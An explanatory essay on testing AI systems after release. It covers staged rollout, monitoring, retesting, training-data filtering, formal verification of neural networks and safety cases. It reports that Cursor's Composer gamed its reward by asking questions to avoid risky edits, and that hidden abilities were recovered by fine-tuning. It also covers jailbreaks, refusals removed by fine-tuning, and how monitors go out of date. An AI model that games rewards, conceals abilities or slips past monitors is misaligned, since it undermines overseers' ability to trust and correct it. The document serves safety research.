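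Composer comes closest to continual learning among these products, although it is built for programming. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the result. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, or more than 30 a week, while METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Composer is still a borderline case of continual learning, because each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

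### A child who grows up after the test

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy compared a general system to a child. The comparison fits best for systems that keep learning after testing. A chemistry exam could accurately measure what a five-year-old knows but be almost useless for predicting what she will know at 25.

Testing how the child learns would be more useful. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Before release, developers would let copies of a system learn in a closed environment, from both ordinary and hostile users, and record the abilities and tendencies the copies developed. After release, monitors would try to forecast how each copy would change. They warn that such forecasts may face fundamental limits, as forecasts of other changing systems do. Simulated users are another weak point. Jackson and colleagues found the user much harder to imitate than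 the computer, which is partly why they train on real interactions.

The system differs from a child in two ways. A company can save a copy of it every day and go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong. But the company can also combine the lessons from millions of conversations, so the system could change much faster than a child does. Wilf-Townsend points out that if every customer's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users. No developer could run a full set of tests on each.

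### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can also test a system in use through a staged release, giving it to a small group first and expanding access if nothing serious goes wrong. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A tester who tries 3,000 random cases has a 3% chance of seeing it. If the service will eventually have ten million uses a day and the developer starts with 1% of them, or 100,000 a day, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. A full release would have produced about 100 failures on the first day.

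Testing a system on its first users works only if they resemble the later ones. A trial with trusted customers is unlikely to include a criminal gang, and a developer that gives the first users fewer tools will not learn what the system can do with more.

Someone also has to notice the failure. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and restrict features or limit how often a customer can use the model if they see a dangerous technique spreading. They think good monitoring could reduce the need for large buffers.

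Serious misuse is hard to monitor for because it is rare. Suppose ten of the day's ten million uses are harmful, and an automated monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will produce about 10,000 alerts, of which nine are real. A second, more expensive check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real one would leave about 109, which a small team could read. The monitor can also go out of date if the system learns from its users. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to the released version may miss new kinds of failure and flag things the system has since learned to do properly.

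### What monitoring found in Composer

Cursor found a modest problem in its live training through monitoring. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply. Cursor tests each new version for significant regressions before releasing it, but Jackson and colleagues credit the discovery to monitoring rather than to those tests.

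Live training had given Composer a bad habit rather than a dangerous ability. The case therefore shows that monitoring can catch a gradual change in behaviour, but not that it can catch a new skill at making weapons. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who are trying to get work done will notice. That is plausible when a coding assistant avoids writing code, but a user who wants help with malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

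### Incident reports and retesting

Incident reports can reveal what a company's own monitoring misses. Yampolskiy told Fridman he had contributed many entries to a database of AI accidents collected by the Partnership on AI, an association that includes many large companies. Testers can turn a well-documented report into a test for later versions. But a short list of reports is weak evidence of safety, because people have to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and be willing to report it. Yampolskiy also complained that developers patch individual failures without solving the underlying problem.

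The company schedules described earlier mostly call for new tests after a certain time or a certain increase in computation. Neither rule would have triggered new tests in response to Kojima and colleagues' phrase, which required no extra training. A better list of triggers would include new tools, a much larger token budget, permission for customers to fine-tune the model, a published technique that works on similar models, and any serious incident. Each time, the developer could start with the dangerous tasks that the model had come closest to completing, and would not have to repeat every test.

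For systems that keep learning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned and retesting it automatically once it has changed too much from the version that testers examined. It accepts that nobody has fully developed these ideas. Choosing how to measure the change would be hard, because a small change to the parameters can greatly change what a model does. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a hidden ability by training on a single example. Frequent retesting could also backfire if the system learned to pass the tests without becoming safer.

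### Learning from harm

Use after release provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, because the conditions are real, users try things that no tester would think of, and the samples are very large. Cursor, for example, could detect that users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits after an update. A test with a few hundred tasks would be too noisy to detect such a small difference.

Testing after release means that people discover dangers by being harmed by them. Fridman described the view that developers should keep building AI in the open until the dangers become clear enough for regulators and engineers to respond. He compared AI to cars, whose benefits most people think are worth the deaths they cause. Yampolskiy replied that such a decision requires data, and that collecting it would mean experimenting on eight billion people who have not consented. He said people can replace a password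 and a credit card after an ordinary hack, but would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

Each position makes sense for a different kind of failure. Releasing a system to find out how often it gets dates wrong is reasonable, because early mistakes will do little damage and help prevent later ones. But it would be reckless to find out this way whether a system can help someone make a pathogen, since the first success might kill a great many people.

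It also matters whether the developer can withdraw the system after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards, remove a tool or withdraw the model within hours. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone with a copy can keep using the model, remove its safeguards and add any improvements others discover later. Retesting a published model can still show banks, hospitals and governments what to prepare for, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. Tests before publication therefore have to allow for years of better tools and fine-tuning, and the buffer should be larger.

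## Reducing what has to be tested

A developer who can't test a system thoroughly can try to build one that needs less testing. The most direct way is to build it for a single job.

### Narrow systems and restricted domains

Yampolskiy told Fridman that he loves AI and wants people to build systems that are superhuman at specific problems, such as protein folding, but that he opposes general superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes complete verification as trivial in the simplest case, a fixed tic-tac-toe program.

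A system that predicts how proteins fold is much harder to test than one that plays tic-tac-toe. Proteins are chains built from 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences, too many to test. But researchers know what the system is supposed to do, and they can compare a predicted shape with one measured in a laboratory. A narrow system can therefore have too many inputs to test them all and still have a specification and a way to recognise wrong answers.

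A program that designs medicines might also design poisons, but the tester at least knows what to look for. For automated medical research, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests a specification that limits how harmful the molecules may be.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of general AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task. Testers could then check each service against its own specification. But people will combine the services, and fifty services can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A service that finds security flaws for a program's owner and another that writes code on request could both pass their tests, yet together they might make a good hacking tool.

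A developer can also keep a flexible system but restrict the conditions in which people use it. A self-driving car company can limit its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, so that testing resembles later use. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles without the test driver intervening would suggest a failure rate probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. That "probably" is fairly weak, since by the rule of three the rate could be as high as three failures per million miles. Conditions can also change inside the permitted area, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around cars they know will give way.

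Restricting a language model is harder. A bank can put a general model on its website and tell it to discuss only bank accounts, but the model keeps all its other abilities, and a customer who gets around the instruction can use them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users evaded ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Restrictions on a model's surroundings can fail too, as they did when a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's hacking tests to the internet. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such restrictions would be at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence.

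The main objection to narrow systems is that general ones are more useful. A company that wants a narrow tool has to collect data and train a model, while a general model may do the same job from one sentence of instructions. A general model can also do jobs that are too small or unusual for anyone to build a tool for. Narrow systems are therefore a realistic substitute where one task, such as protein folding, is valuable enough to justify the work. But few companies will give up general models voluntarily.

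### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A general model can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document containing at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

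The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on general knowledge as the one trained on unfiltered data, but on one form of the biology test they did no better than guessing. The original test had four options per question, and anyone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology.

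The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted substantially through 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards can consistently be undone in a few hundred steps or fewer, and the password-locked models described earlier often recovered most of a hidden ability from a single example. Resistance on this scale is good evidence that the knowledge was missing, which makes a low test score much more informative.

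Still, the attack took only 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be the bigger obstacle. Creating the data sets and tests they used cost more than $200,000.

Filtering did not stop the models from doing well on the biology questions when they were given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did prevent this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A model with a search tool may therefore need much less knowledge of its own to answer such questions.

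Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can learn rudeness from almost any part of its training data.

Hacking ability may be hard to remove by filtering training data because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model lost 9.5 points on a hacking test but kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the previous model. A tester would still have to assume that the filtered model is capable of hacking, much like the unfiltered one.

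### Proving things about a neural network

Undecidability rules out a method that can verify every possible program, but people can still prove properties of one particular network. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with an input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. A quick method tracks the range of each value. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this only shows that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and y equals x. If x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

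Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 ReLUs might require checking 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A good verifier avoids most of these by showing that many units are either always on or always off within the range of inputs it is checking.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together they take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

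In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. For example, they proved that 42 networks never report that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking another property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing, and the verifier timed out on four more. They also found an input on which one network's output contradicted the original table.

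One property failed on 35 networks, and the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. They had specified that "clear" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. But the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which sometimes made "clear" the worst-rated option. The verifier had correctly found violations of an unnecessary requirement.

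Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
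|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is sensible throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a chosen image don't change its label |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Specified pixel changes to a chosen image don't change its label |

The best tool proved all 18 claims about VGGNet16, but each claim covers only images close to one picture. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times larger than VGGNet16. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are also harder to verify. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

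The closest the competition came to language was a network with about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences, for example by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then had to determine whether the small network gives the right label everywhere within a box of values around several paraphrases. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662, though a counterexample may not match any real sentence. The proofs don't cover the larger model.

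The tools make mistakes too. Organisers penalised the winner once for a wrong answer or missing counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. This supports Yampolskiy's complaint that a verifier is software that needs verifying. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. That would help a lot, because a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months, mostly by Anthropic's Claude, and checkable proofs would let people rely on its results without having to trust its code.

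An aircraft may still be unsafe even when the proofs about its neural network are correct. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research had examined one piece of advice at a time, while a real aircraft receives new advice every second and moves in between. They worked backwards from collisions to check whether the system could allow one. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and another that flies straight, they found flight paths that ended in a collision.

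### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bak and Tran needed both the networks and equations for how aircraft move. The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues extends this approach to AI in general. In the proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

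For an aircraft, the world model can be a few equations and the specification a minimum distance. Both are harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice to stop taking a medicine does harm depends on the patient, the dose and what the patient does next. The world model would have to include all of that, and people would still disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably determine what a model believes. They also note that safety is often easier to specify for services with one task.

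Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to critics who say the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The guarantee therefore soon becomes too weak for a system that acts continuously.

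They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is true, but the proposal needs a model that people can check, and the AI's model could be hidden in billions of parameters. Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

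On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy called the proposal wonderful research but said it would not permanently solve the problem. He also wanted proofs about the hardware and the communication with people. He doubts that anyone can write a person's state of mind into a theorem. This matters most for a general assistant and much less for a power-station controller, because engineers can write down most of what they want from the controller.

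### A safety case and its weakest step

Where a proof isn't available, a developer can combine weaker evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard argument that a system is unable to cause some serious harm. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not break into an electricity company's control system, even with every restriction removed. The argument would have six steps:

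| Step | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Experts have listed the ways to use the model for such an attack. | Past attacks, expert analysis |
| 2. A model that fails certain test tasks can't carry out any of them. | Analysis of the skills each attack needs |
| 3. The model fails those tasks, even after fine-tuning. | Test results |
| 4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there. | Practice on password-locked models, evidence from the model's internals |
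| 5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks while people use it. | Forecasts, a buffer, retesting |
| 6. The experts are about as good at finding attacks as the users and the model are. | Comparisons between teams |

The argument holds only if every step is true. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 74% chance of holding.

Step 3 is the easiest to establish, because the developer can run the tests. Filtered training data would strengthen step 4, since the developer could explain why the ability is missing. Evidence from inside the model might help too, but the methods for getting it are still immature, and the blue team in the audit game did not trust it enough to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues write that researchers have done little work on how a network that lacks knowledge differs internally from one in which training has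 only suppressed it.

A common mistake is to use refusals as evidence for steps 3 and 4. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of arguing that a system can't cause serious harm, however anyone modifies it, because it was trained to refuse forbidden requests. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so they can't support a claim about every possible modification.

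The sixth step is the weakest. Developers can practise bringing out hidden abilities and leave a larger buffer for later improvements, but they can't test for attacks missing from the list in step 1.

Comparing lists of attacks from two teams working separately could give a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If each team lists 20 attacks and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the teams have found 24. If only five appear on both lists, the estimate is 80, and the teams would have missed 45. But people with similar training tend to think of the same attacks, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

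The sixth step also becomes less believable as models improve. Yampolskiy told Fridman that squirrels planning to kill humans would never consider the methods that humans could think of. Experts can plausibly anticipate what a model weaker than themselves might try, but their failure to find an attack would be poor evidence that a much stronger model couldn't find one.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will argue that models lack dangerous abilities, but that developers will need other arguments once their models cross dangerous thresholds. That may already have happened with hacking, since OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of ability in Astra. A developer in that position has to argue that its model won't use the ability and that nobody will remove the model's restrictions or steal its parameters, none of which capability tests can establish.
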